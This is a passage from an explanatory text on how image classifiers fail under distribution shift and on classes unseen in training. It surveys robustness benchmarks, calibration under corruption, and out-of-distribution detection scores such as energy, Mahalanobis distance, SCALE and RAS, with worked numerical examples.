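Importance weighting works because multiplying p_train(x) by w(x) gives p_test(x), so a weighted average over old pictures equals an unweighted average over new ones. In the wildlife example, dusk pictures get a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12 and daylight pictures get 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42. The weighted error rate on the summer test set is then 0.95 × 0.42 × 2% + 0.05 × 12 × 20% = 12.8%, which is the winter error rate. To calculate this, the developer needs to know the shares of dusk and daylight pictures in winter but doesn't need to label any winter pictures.

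Developers can use the same weights in training, so that errors on dusk pictures count more. If 500 of 10,000 training pictures show dusk, weighting can make them count as 6,000 of the 10,000, but it adds no information beyond those 500 pictures. An average over the weighted set is about as noisy as one over 1,360 unweighted pictures, by a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

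Reweighting fails where p_train(x) is zero. If the park switches to infrared cameras at night, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and the old data contains no infrared pictures to weight. In the zoo example, a few training pictures of bears on concrete could be weighted up until the shortcut stopped lowering the training loss, but if there are none, reweighting cannot help.

### Benchmarks for four kinds of change

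Robustness researchers have built separate benchmarks for corruptions, changes of setting, unseen varieties and re-collected test sets.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The types are grouped into noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation). A network's score for each type is the sum of its error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over the 15 types, times 100.

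| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

Most of ResNet-50's apparent advantage over AlexNet in robustness comes from its lower error on clean images. For example, if AlexNet's error rates at five severities of a corruption are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer network's are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, the newer network's corruption error is 250 ÷ 350, or 71%. Subtracting each network's clean error (43.5% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network) at every severity leaves only the error added by the corruption. The sums are then 132.5 for AlexNet and 130 for the newer network, and the ratio rises to 98%. On this relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

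ImageNet-C is still difficult for some newer models. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, drops visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise (the graininess of low light) from severity 4. The paper excludes severity 5 from its main experiments because it alters the pictures too drastically. Some of the errors at that level probably come from information missing from the picture rather than from a weakness in the network.

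Digital corruption also only imitates what happens in a camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES benchmark by displaying 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and taking about 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Some of the photographs are so dark or bright that the object is hardly visible.

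Many researchers use *WILDS* (2020) to study changes of setting. This collection includes Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Camelyon17 contains small patches from lymph node slides, and the classifier must predict whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The patches come from five hospitals, with separate hospitals for training and testing. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which is probably the main source of variation. In iWildCam, the test photographs come from camera traps in new places, with new angles, lighting and vegetation. iWildCam has 323,847 photographs and 182 animal species, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025).

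On these two sets, Jaeger and colleagues measured the 20-point fall and the small gain in accuracy described earlier, so we can't predict how much accuracy will change from the fact of a new hospital or camera alone.

BREEDS tests classifiers on unseen varieties of known classes. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, trains on some members of each group and tests on others. A classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on different ones. Jaeger and colleagues built a smaller version from CIFAR-100. They took 19 groups of five related classes, held out one class in each group from training, and had the classifier predict only the group. This left 38,000 training pictures and 11,400 pictures of held-out varieties.

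Accuracy can drop even when a new test set is collected to match the original as closely as possible. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating the process used to gather ImageNet's original test pictures, yet classifiers were substantially less accurate on it. Small differences in how people selected the pictures were enough to cause the drop, without any blurring or change of classes.

### Accuracy on the line

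When developers cannot test a classifier under new conditions, its accuracy under the old ones is often the best available predictor of how accurate it will be. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested each on ordinary and shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points for many datasets fell almost exactly on a straight line.

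| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

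R² is the share of the variation that the line explains, so 1 is a perfect fit. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ordinary training data moved the model along the line but rarely off it.

The line is straight only after a transformation. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues applied the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near its ends (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). They also gave a simple model in which such a line must appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has this accuracy:

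ordinary accuracy = Φ(θ·μ ÷ (σ‖θ‖))

The shift multiplies the centre by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ:

shifted accuracy = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) ÷ (γσ‖θ‖))

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any θ chosen without knowledge of it, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. What remains is a line through zero with slope α ÷ γ:

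Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy would get 81.5% under the shift, a loss of 8.5 points, while one with 99% would get 94.8%, a loss of 4.2 points.

The model assumes that data form round clouds, which real pictures do not, but it correctly predicts one of the exceptions. Adding plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 changes the shape of the data cloud as well as its size, and the fit drops to an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same pattern of correlations as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

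Camelyon17 is the more worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pre-training on ImageNet removed the spread. A hospital choosing between two such classifiers would learn very little from their test scores on the familiar hospitals.

Ordinary and shifted accuracy can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class. Shortcuts can have the same effect when the model relies on them instead of the features that matter. The linear relation between the two accuracies therefore holds on many benchmarks but not always, and it is weakest in a medical setting where people would most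 like to rely on it.

### Remedies

The line is a useful standard for judging remedies. A remedy that raises both ordinary and shifted accuracy may move a classifier up the line without making it more robust than other classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as cropped, recoloured or noisy ones. It helps most when the alterations resemble the shift the classifier will face. Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds. This is partly why they ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. On Camelyon17, strong augmentation greatly narrowed the spread between models but did not eliminate it. Baek and colleagues found that adding real variation in lighting and camera settings to the usual digital alterations improved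 robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

They also tried changing the camera's sensor settings instead of the network. With well-chosen settings, the small network EfficientNet performed about as well as much heavier transformers. The best settings for a classifier were not always those that look best to people, so automatic exposure may be a poor choice when the pictures are only for a classifier.

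Larger and more varied pre-training exposes the network to conditions missing from the task's own data. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, models pre-trained on ImageNet scored higher on both ordinary and shifted data. On re-collected CIFAR-10 sets and satellite images, their ordinary and shifted accuracy followed the same linear relation as for models without pre-training, but on iWildCam the relation was different. This may be because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

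ImageNet includes CIFAR-10's classes, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on its data. The accuracy gap between the original and re-collected test sets was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it did not disappear. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the original data too closely, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

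Domain adaptation uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Much of the theory behind it rests on bounds of this form:

|ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions

This suggests training a network whose features have similar distributions in both settings, for instance by penalising differences between hospital A's features and hospital B's. The bound is uninformative when the distance is large, and it cannot predict the tight lines found in practice. Matching the features can also do harm. If bears appear in half the old pictures but 80% of the new ones, forcing the two sets of features to match may push some bears into the region for apes.

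Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier after deployment, using the pictures as they arrive. A common version recalculates the means and standard deviations that the network uses to standardise its features. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but dusk pictures have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A dusk picture with a value of 7 would score (7 − 10) ÷ 2 = −1.5 with the training figures, which is unusually low. With the new figures it scores (7 − 6) ÷ 1 = +1, which is correctly high for dusk. The adjustment can do harm when a batch is unusual for another reason. If every recent picture shows a bear, for example, it may remove the feature that distinguishes bears.

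### What happens to the confidence scores

None of these remedies prevents every error, so users need the confidence score to detect the rest. Ideally, average confidence would fall as fast as accuracy, which would at least show users that something was wrong. If accuracy dropped from 95% to 60% but average confidence dropped only to 80%, confidence would be 20 points too high.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this gap on corrupted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them under 16 types of corruption at five severities each, for 80 combinations. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased, with every method they tested. The table gives the median expected calibration error across the combinations and the upper quartile, which three quarters of the combinations fell below.

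| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling does well on ordinary pictures because developers choose the temperature using such pictures, but the temperature stays the same when the pictures change. On shifted advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no scaling.

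The ensemble held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Size alone does not explain this, since Ovadia and colleagues found that a single network with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. This is plausibly because separately trained networks agree on familiar pictures but make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence on the unfamiliar pictures. The networks are now old, and the ranking of methods varied. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that proved difficult to train on larger datasets did best.

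Calibration and ranking are independent, however, so a badly calibrated score might still support a good threshold. Jaeger and colleagues tested this by running the guaranteed-risk algorithm on ConfidNet's scores for CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images, where the error rate among accepted predictions exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images, the error rate rose above the target, and it rose further as the corruption became more severe.

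The error rate among accepted pictures can rise even when the classifier rejects more pictures. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 of 1,500 ordinary pictures, and 140 of those (14%) are misclassified. After the pictures are corrupted, many scores fall and the same threshold accepts only 700, but 210 of those (30%) are misclassified.

Lowering δ, the accepted probability that the algorithm's guarantee fails, gives a stricter threshold. The stricter thresholds stayed within the target under somewhat stronger corruption. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that practitioners could choose δ based on how much shift they expect, though this gives them only a safety margin and doesn't guarantee that the target will be met. A developer who can label some pictures from the new setting would do better to run the algorithm again on those.

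### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. It is hard to say what would count as a shift for them, because their training data are so broad and developers often do not publish them. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for objects that the training data probably cover poorly, such as those that play little part in the scene and those in an unusual or damaged form.

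They measured how strongly a picture x supports a category c with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) ÷ (p(x) p(c))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a category's probability given the picture with its probability in general. Suppose 1% of all pictures contain a fork. If a clear photograph raises that to 90%, the PMI is log 90, or 4.5. If a fork half hidden behind a plate raises it only to 5%, the PMI is log 5, or 1.6. The true probabilities are unknown, so Lin and colleagues estimated PMI using CLIP-type models. They put a picture-category pair in the hard set if several of these models agreed that the link was weak, and in the simple set if the models disagreed. People then checked the selection.

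The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Ten leading models, both open and closed, did notably worse on it than on ordinary pictures, even though the categories were common. This is good evidence that broad training has not removed errors on known classes, but weaker evidence that shift causes them. The benchmark favours objects that other models have trouble detecting, and a small, half-hidden fork would be difficult even if the training data had contained thousands of them. According to its paper, the benchmark barely overlaps with the training data of open models, but this does not show whether the models did worse because the pictures were unfamiliar or because they were difficult.

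Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, isolate a cause more directly by editing pictures. They erase an object but leave the things that usually accompany it, then ask the model whether the object is there. A model that relies on the scene will output "yes". As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The difference between the two error rates measures the model's reliance on the scene.

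Reliance explains why ordinary rankings can mislead. Across 18 models, the ranking on questions about random objects was nearly unrelated to the ranking on questions about objects that the scene suggested (a rank correlation of −0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error in a new setting as follows:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of misleading questions

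Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 50 points, while model B has an ordinary error of 15% and a reliance of 20 points. A is better when no questions are misleading. If 80% of the questions are misleading, A's predicted error is 50% and B's is 31%. Their predicted errors are equal when one question in six is misleading.

In tests fixed in advance on two new image collections, choosing models by this formula cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. It did not produce a similar improvement on a third collection, COCO. Confidence was a poor basis for choosing a model in these experiments, because misled models often remained highly confident. When text pasted on an image said that a visible object was absent, the most confident model's error was more than 40 percentage points higher than the best model's.

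### Detecting the shift itself

A developer can detect a change in the pictures before anyone has counted the errors by training a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. If it does reliably better than chance on held-out pictures, the distribution has changed. Its output also gives the importance weight. With equal numbers of old and new pictures, an output of 80% for "new" gives a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

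A detectable change is not always harmful, as the vision transformer's results on iWildCam show. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the harm without labels, by measuring how often two networks give the same answer on the same pictures. When networks' accuracies on ordinary and shifted pictures follow a line, their rates of agreement tend to follow a similar one, so developers can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted pictures. The method needs several networks, and it does not work in settings like Camelyon17, where accuracies do not follow a line.

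If the developer knows what kind of change to look for, a specialised detector can count it. Such detectors make mistakes, but their error rates can be measured on a labelled sample and removed from the total. Mohammad and Younis use the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A detector that finds 80% of misleading pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others might flag half of a batch. After correction for these errors, the estimated share of misleading pictures in the batch is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1), or about 57%. This calculation can't identify which pictures are misleading.

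Flagging individual shifted pictures is harder. Baek and colleagues applied three scores used in OOD detection, including maximum softmax probability, to ordinary pictures, pictures of textures from outside the training classes, and the rephotographed pictures in ImageNet-ES. The scores clearly separated the ordinary pictures from the textures, but the rephotographed pictures' scores were spread across the whole range between them. Researchers disagree about whether such pictures should count as outliers. Either way, any threshold on these scores would accept some of them and reject others, and the rejected ones would not necessarily be those the classifier got wrong.

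## Errors on classes never seen in training

When an image belongs to a class never seen in training, every label the classifier can choose is wrong. The system therefore has to withhold its prediction, which requires a low confidence score, but ordinary classifiers often give such images a high one.

### How an unknown object gets a high probability

With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to:

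probability of ape = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(bear logit − ape logit))

A classifier trained on apes and bears gives ape 98% whenever the ape logit is 4 points above the bear logit, whatever the picture shows. The gap between the logits is a weighted sum of features, and training selects features and weights that separate apes from bears. A picture of something else can contain the same features by accident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently misclassifies an airplane because the picture contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Training does not correct this because the training set contains no airplanes, so high confidence on them never raises the loss.

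Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which could help detect objects from new classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives one picture the logits (10, 5, 5) and another the logits (5, 0, 0). The differences between the logits are the same, so both pictures get a top probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × exp(−5)), or about 0.987. But the largest logit is 10 for the first picture and 5 for the second. If the network's logits tend to be lower on objects from classes it never learned, the second picture is more likely to show such an object.

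### Near and far new classes

Researchers use separate image sets to test near classes, such as meerkats, and far classes, such as house numbers. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) includes CIFAR-10 among the near sets, and handwritten digits and house numbers among the far sets.

Researchers commonly test ImageNet classifiers on two near sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, and three far sets: iNaturalist (wild species), Textures (surface patterns such as stripes) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

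The same images can be closer to one training set than to another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses CLIP's image features to measure the distance between image collections, then sorts the collections into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers fall in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

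### Open sets, outliers and anomalies

Three research communities work on inputs of unknown kinds, and they set their systems different tasks.

In an example of **open-set recognition** from Yang and colleagues, researchers train a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and then test it on all ten. The classifier must identify the six digits it was trained on and reject the other four.

Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They call the region of feature space far from all training examples open space, and they define the risk of a classifier that assigns part of it to a known class. Within a large ball around the data, this is:

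open-space risk = volume of open space assigned to the class ÷ total volume assigned to the class

For example, a classifier with a flat boundary between apes and bears labels everything on one side "ape", however far it is from any real ape. If that side has a volume of 1,000 and only 10 of it lies near training apes, the risk is 990 ÷ 1,000, or 0.99. A closed boundary enclosing a volume of 12, including the same 10, would have a risk of 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. Training should minimise a combination of this risk and the errors on the training data, because a boundary drawn too tightly would reject real apes. The final layer of an ordinary neural network draws flat boundaries, so it has the same weakness.

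**OOD detection** has nearly the same goal for image classifiers, though according to Yang and colleagues it covers a broader range of learning tasks and methods. Researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset and take the outliers from others. For example, they test classifiers of animals and vehicles on images of house numbers.

**Anomaly detection** starts from a definition of what is normal and does not require the system to tell normal classes apart. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, for which steaks, cats and dogs are all anomalies. An anomaly can also be a change in appearance within a known kind of object. For example, a factory system that inspects bottles for defects should flag a scratched bottle as an anomaly, even though a classifier should still label it a bottle.

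### Maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance

Most scores for detecting new classes work with an already trained classifier. The developer computes the score for held-out images of known classes and sets a threshold that, for example, 95% of them reach.

**Maximum logit** uses the largest raw logit, before softmax:

maximum logit = max over classes of the logit

The **energy score** uses all the logits:

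energy score = log(sum over all classes of exp(logit))

The energy score is 10.01 for the logits (10, 5, 5) and 5.01 for (5, 0, 0), so it separates the two pictures about as well as the maximum logit does. Some researchers define energy with the opposite sign, so that low values indicate a familiar picture. The two scores differ more when several classes have similar logits. For (5, 5, 5), the maximum logit is 5, but the energy score is 6.10. The top probability is only 33%, so a threshold on energy may accept a picture that a threshold on the top probability rejects.

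A simple identity connects the three scores:

log(top probability) = maximum logit − energy score

The top probability subtracts out the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. That level carries information about whether a picture's class was in the training set. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an average energy score of 17.2 on ImageNet test pictures, 14.0 on SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, and 11.4 on iNaturalist. The ImageNet scores had a standard deviation of 4.4, so many ImageNet pictures scored below the SSB-Hard average.

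**Mahalanobis distance** uses the features instead of the logits. It measures how far a picture lies from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average feature vector μ of each class.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together.
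4. For a new picture with features h, calculate (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) for every class.
5. Take the smallest result and put a minus sign in front, so that a high score means familiar.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the ape average by 2 on the first feature has a distance of 2² ÷ 4 = 1. A picture that differs by 2 on the second has a distance of 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16. The second picture is much more unusual because apes hardly vary in the second feature.

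To compare such scores, researchers use the AUROC with an outlier label, which is 1 for pictures from outside the training distribution and 0 for the others. The AUROC is then the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random outlier. Guglielmo and Masana list these results for the ResNet-50:

| Score | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
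|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 72.1% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Maximum logit | 72.5% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 79.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.5% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 89.8% | 69.3% |
| SCALE | 77.2% | 85.3% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |

Keeping the level of the logits improved detection by 2 to 6 points on the far sets but made almost no difference on the near ones. Because three of the five sets are far, an average over all five favours methods that do well on the far sets, which are easier.

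Mahalanobis distance did well on textures but no better than chance on SSB-Hard, partly because feature vectors vary in length. Later researchers rescaled the vectors to a common length before computing the distance. *A Systematic Analysis* reports that, on ImageNet models, this version was the best of the compared scores in 34% of cases, while the original was best in 6%.

SCALE, the best method in the table, changes the features before computing the energy. It adds up all of a picture's features, divides by the sum of the largest ones to get a ratio r, and multiplies every feature by exp(r). If the features are (4, 3, 2, 1) and the divisor is the sum of the top two, r is 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43, and the multiplier is 4.2. The method assumes that features cannot be negative, which is true of a ResNet but not of many newer networks. With (4, 3, −2, −6), the sum is −1 and the multiplier drops to 0.87,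 although the two largest features are unchanged.

Guglielmo and Masana propose an alternative, RAS, that avoids this ratio. They sort the features of each training picture by size and average the sorted lists into one reference list. For a new picture, they replace the largest feature with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second, and so on. If the reference list is (6, 3, 1), a picture with the features (9, 1, 4) becomes (6, 1, 3). This keeps the features' ranking but removes unusual magnitudes. Unlike SCALE, RAS needs no tuning on outliers.

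### Whether a better classifier is enough

Training a more accurate classifier may help it reject unknown classes, even before a developer computes any special score. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze and colleagues found a strong correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the correlation held across several training losses and network designs. This was not obvious in advance, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might lose the features that reveal unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which groups unknown classes into easy and hard sets by how similar they are in meaning to the known ones. SSB-Hard comes from this benchmark.

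If a new open-set method also raises accuracy on the known classes, its reported progress in rejecting unknown classes is harder to interpret, because a plain classifier trained to the same accuracy might reject them just as well.

The correlation is not a law, however. Guglielmo and Masana tested five ImageNet classifiers and averaged the AUROC over the five outlier sets:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Energy | SCALE | RAS |
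|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 69.4% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% | 59.4% | 65.2% | 84.9% |

The energy score gets steadily worse as accuracy rises. RAS works almost equally well on all five networks, which suggests that the newer networks still contain useful information about new classes but their raw logits no longer reflect it well.

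Training methods may be part of the reason. *A Systematic Analysis* describes a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. Detection of new classes improved with accuracy up to the original ImageNet recipe, then declined slightly with recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of pictures and their labels. Newer networks are often trained with such recipes, so a developer who replaces an old classifier with a more accurate one should test again how well the classifier rejects new classes, using more than one score.

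### Outlier sets that contained known classes

These comparisons also depend on whether the supposed outliers fall outside the training classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the outlier sets commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers and found severe problems in most. In some, more than half of the pictures contained an object from an ImageNet class.

Pictures of known classes in an outlier set can lower the measured performance of a good detector. Suppose they make up half of the set, and a perfect detector gives them the same distribution of scores as familiar pictures. It ranks familiar pictures above the real outliers every time and above the pictures of known classes half the time, so its AUROC is 75% instead of 100%. A worse detector that rejects known objects because the photographs come from another website would get a higher AUROC.

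Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to replace these sets, checking each picture to confirm it contained no ImageNet class. They also added synthetic pictures as simple tests of particular weaknesses. Results from before 2023 on uncleaned sets deserve caution, especially when methods differ by only a few points.

### Training with outlier examples

Developers can also show the network some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this method, **outlier exposure**, in 2018. It adds a second term to the training loss:

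loss = average loss on labelled training pictures + α × average loss on outlier pictures

The target for a training picture is its correct class, while the target for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. The weight α sets how much the outliers count in the loss. For a two-class network, the loss on an outlier is −½ log(first probability) − ½ log(second probability). If the network assigns an airplane picture 98% to ape and 2% to bear, the loss is 1.97. If it assigns 50% to each, the loss is 0.69, the lowest possible value. Training therefore lowers the top probability on the outliers, in the hope that it will also be low on other new classes.

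Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a separate set of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs. Training with the outliers also lowered accuracy on known classes, including under covariate shift.

A related method gives the network an extra class for "anything else", with outlier examples as its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. At test time, the classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

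The choice of examples matters more than the choice between the two methods. A developer who knows which unwanted objects are likely, such as people and vehicles in front of a wildlife camera, can train on examples of them, but nobody can collect examples of every object that might appear on a road.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues argue more broadly that the usual scores cannot reliably detect new classes because they don't measure whether a picture comes from a different distribution. Scores based on the logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether a picture's features are far from those of the training pictures. A picture from a new class can therefore get a confident prediction or have features close to those of the training pictures, while a picture from the training distribution can get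 an uncertain prediction or have features far from them.

A classifier can also be uncertain about images from classes it was trained on, as when an ImageNet photograph shows objects from several ImageNet classes. Li, Lu and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated such photographs from the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

A classifier can also be confident about a picture from a new class. Confidence scores were no better than chance at distinguishing striped surfaces in the Textures set from familiar pictures. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average.

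Measuring distance in feature space does not reliably identify images from new classes if the network never learned the relevant features. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and their features almost completely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

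To estimate how much information is missing in larger networks, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new-class pictures, although a real detector would not have the new-class pictures in advance. They call one minus this classifier's AUROC the irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, it was still above 5% for the largest model, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The word "irreducible" is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

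Even when the features contain information that distinguishes new classes from training classes, the detector has to use the right features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the most useful directions depended on the outliers. In one vision transformer, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

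Several standard remedies fail for related reasons, according to Li, Lu and colleagues:

- **Combining logits and features** helped on some sets but not consistently, and it cannot help where the features of old and new classes coincide.
- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** measure uncertainty about the network's own parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of apes and bears, it would vanish, but meerkats would still exist.
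- **Generative models** estimate p(x), the probability of a picture in the training distribution. To decide whether a picture is an outlier, one needs to compare this with its probability among outliers.

A one-dimensional example shows that a perfect model of the training data can detect outliers less well than a badly wrong one. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar inputs is highest at 0 and falls on both sides, and using it as the score gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, gives lower scores to larger numbers throughout the range. Its AUROC is 92% because the outliers lie on the right. If they lay on the left, the same model would do far worse than chance.

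This example also shows a limit of the argument. Detecting outliers optimally requires p(x | outlier), which is by definition unknown for unforeseen classes, so no method can be optimal without assuming something about what those classes will look like. In practice, the question is whether the assumptions behind existing scores hold often enough for the scores to be useful.

*A Systematic Analysis* compares 22 scores for detecting new classes and finds that the best choice depends on the type of network and on how far the new classes are from the training classes. On convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit were among the best scores for near classes, while scores based on class centres and decision boundaries became more competitive for far ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a simplified version of the features reconstructed the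 original. The paper also describes a predictor that chooses a shortlist of good scores using only measurements of a network's training features, without seeing any outliers. When the predictor was fitted on one convolutional design and applied to another, the performance gap between the shortlist's best score and the best available score was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score.

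This result is useful but narrow. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. Choosing among existing scores also cannot recover a distinction that the network never learned, as in the example of the dogs and cats.

Another reply is that if a system is meant to avoid wrong answers, it may be sensible to withhold an answer when the prediction for a familiar picture is uncertain. This weakens half of the objection. The other half remains, because a confident answer about a new class is a silent failure under any definition. The argument shows that good results on one set of outliers do not guarantee good results on the next, but it does not show that the scores are useless. With SCALE, a ResNet-50 separated ImageNet from iNaturalist with an AUROC of 98%.

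### When the list is a set of names

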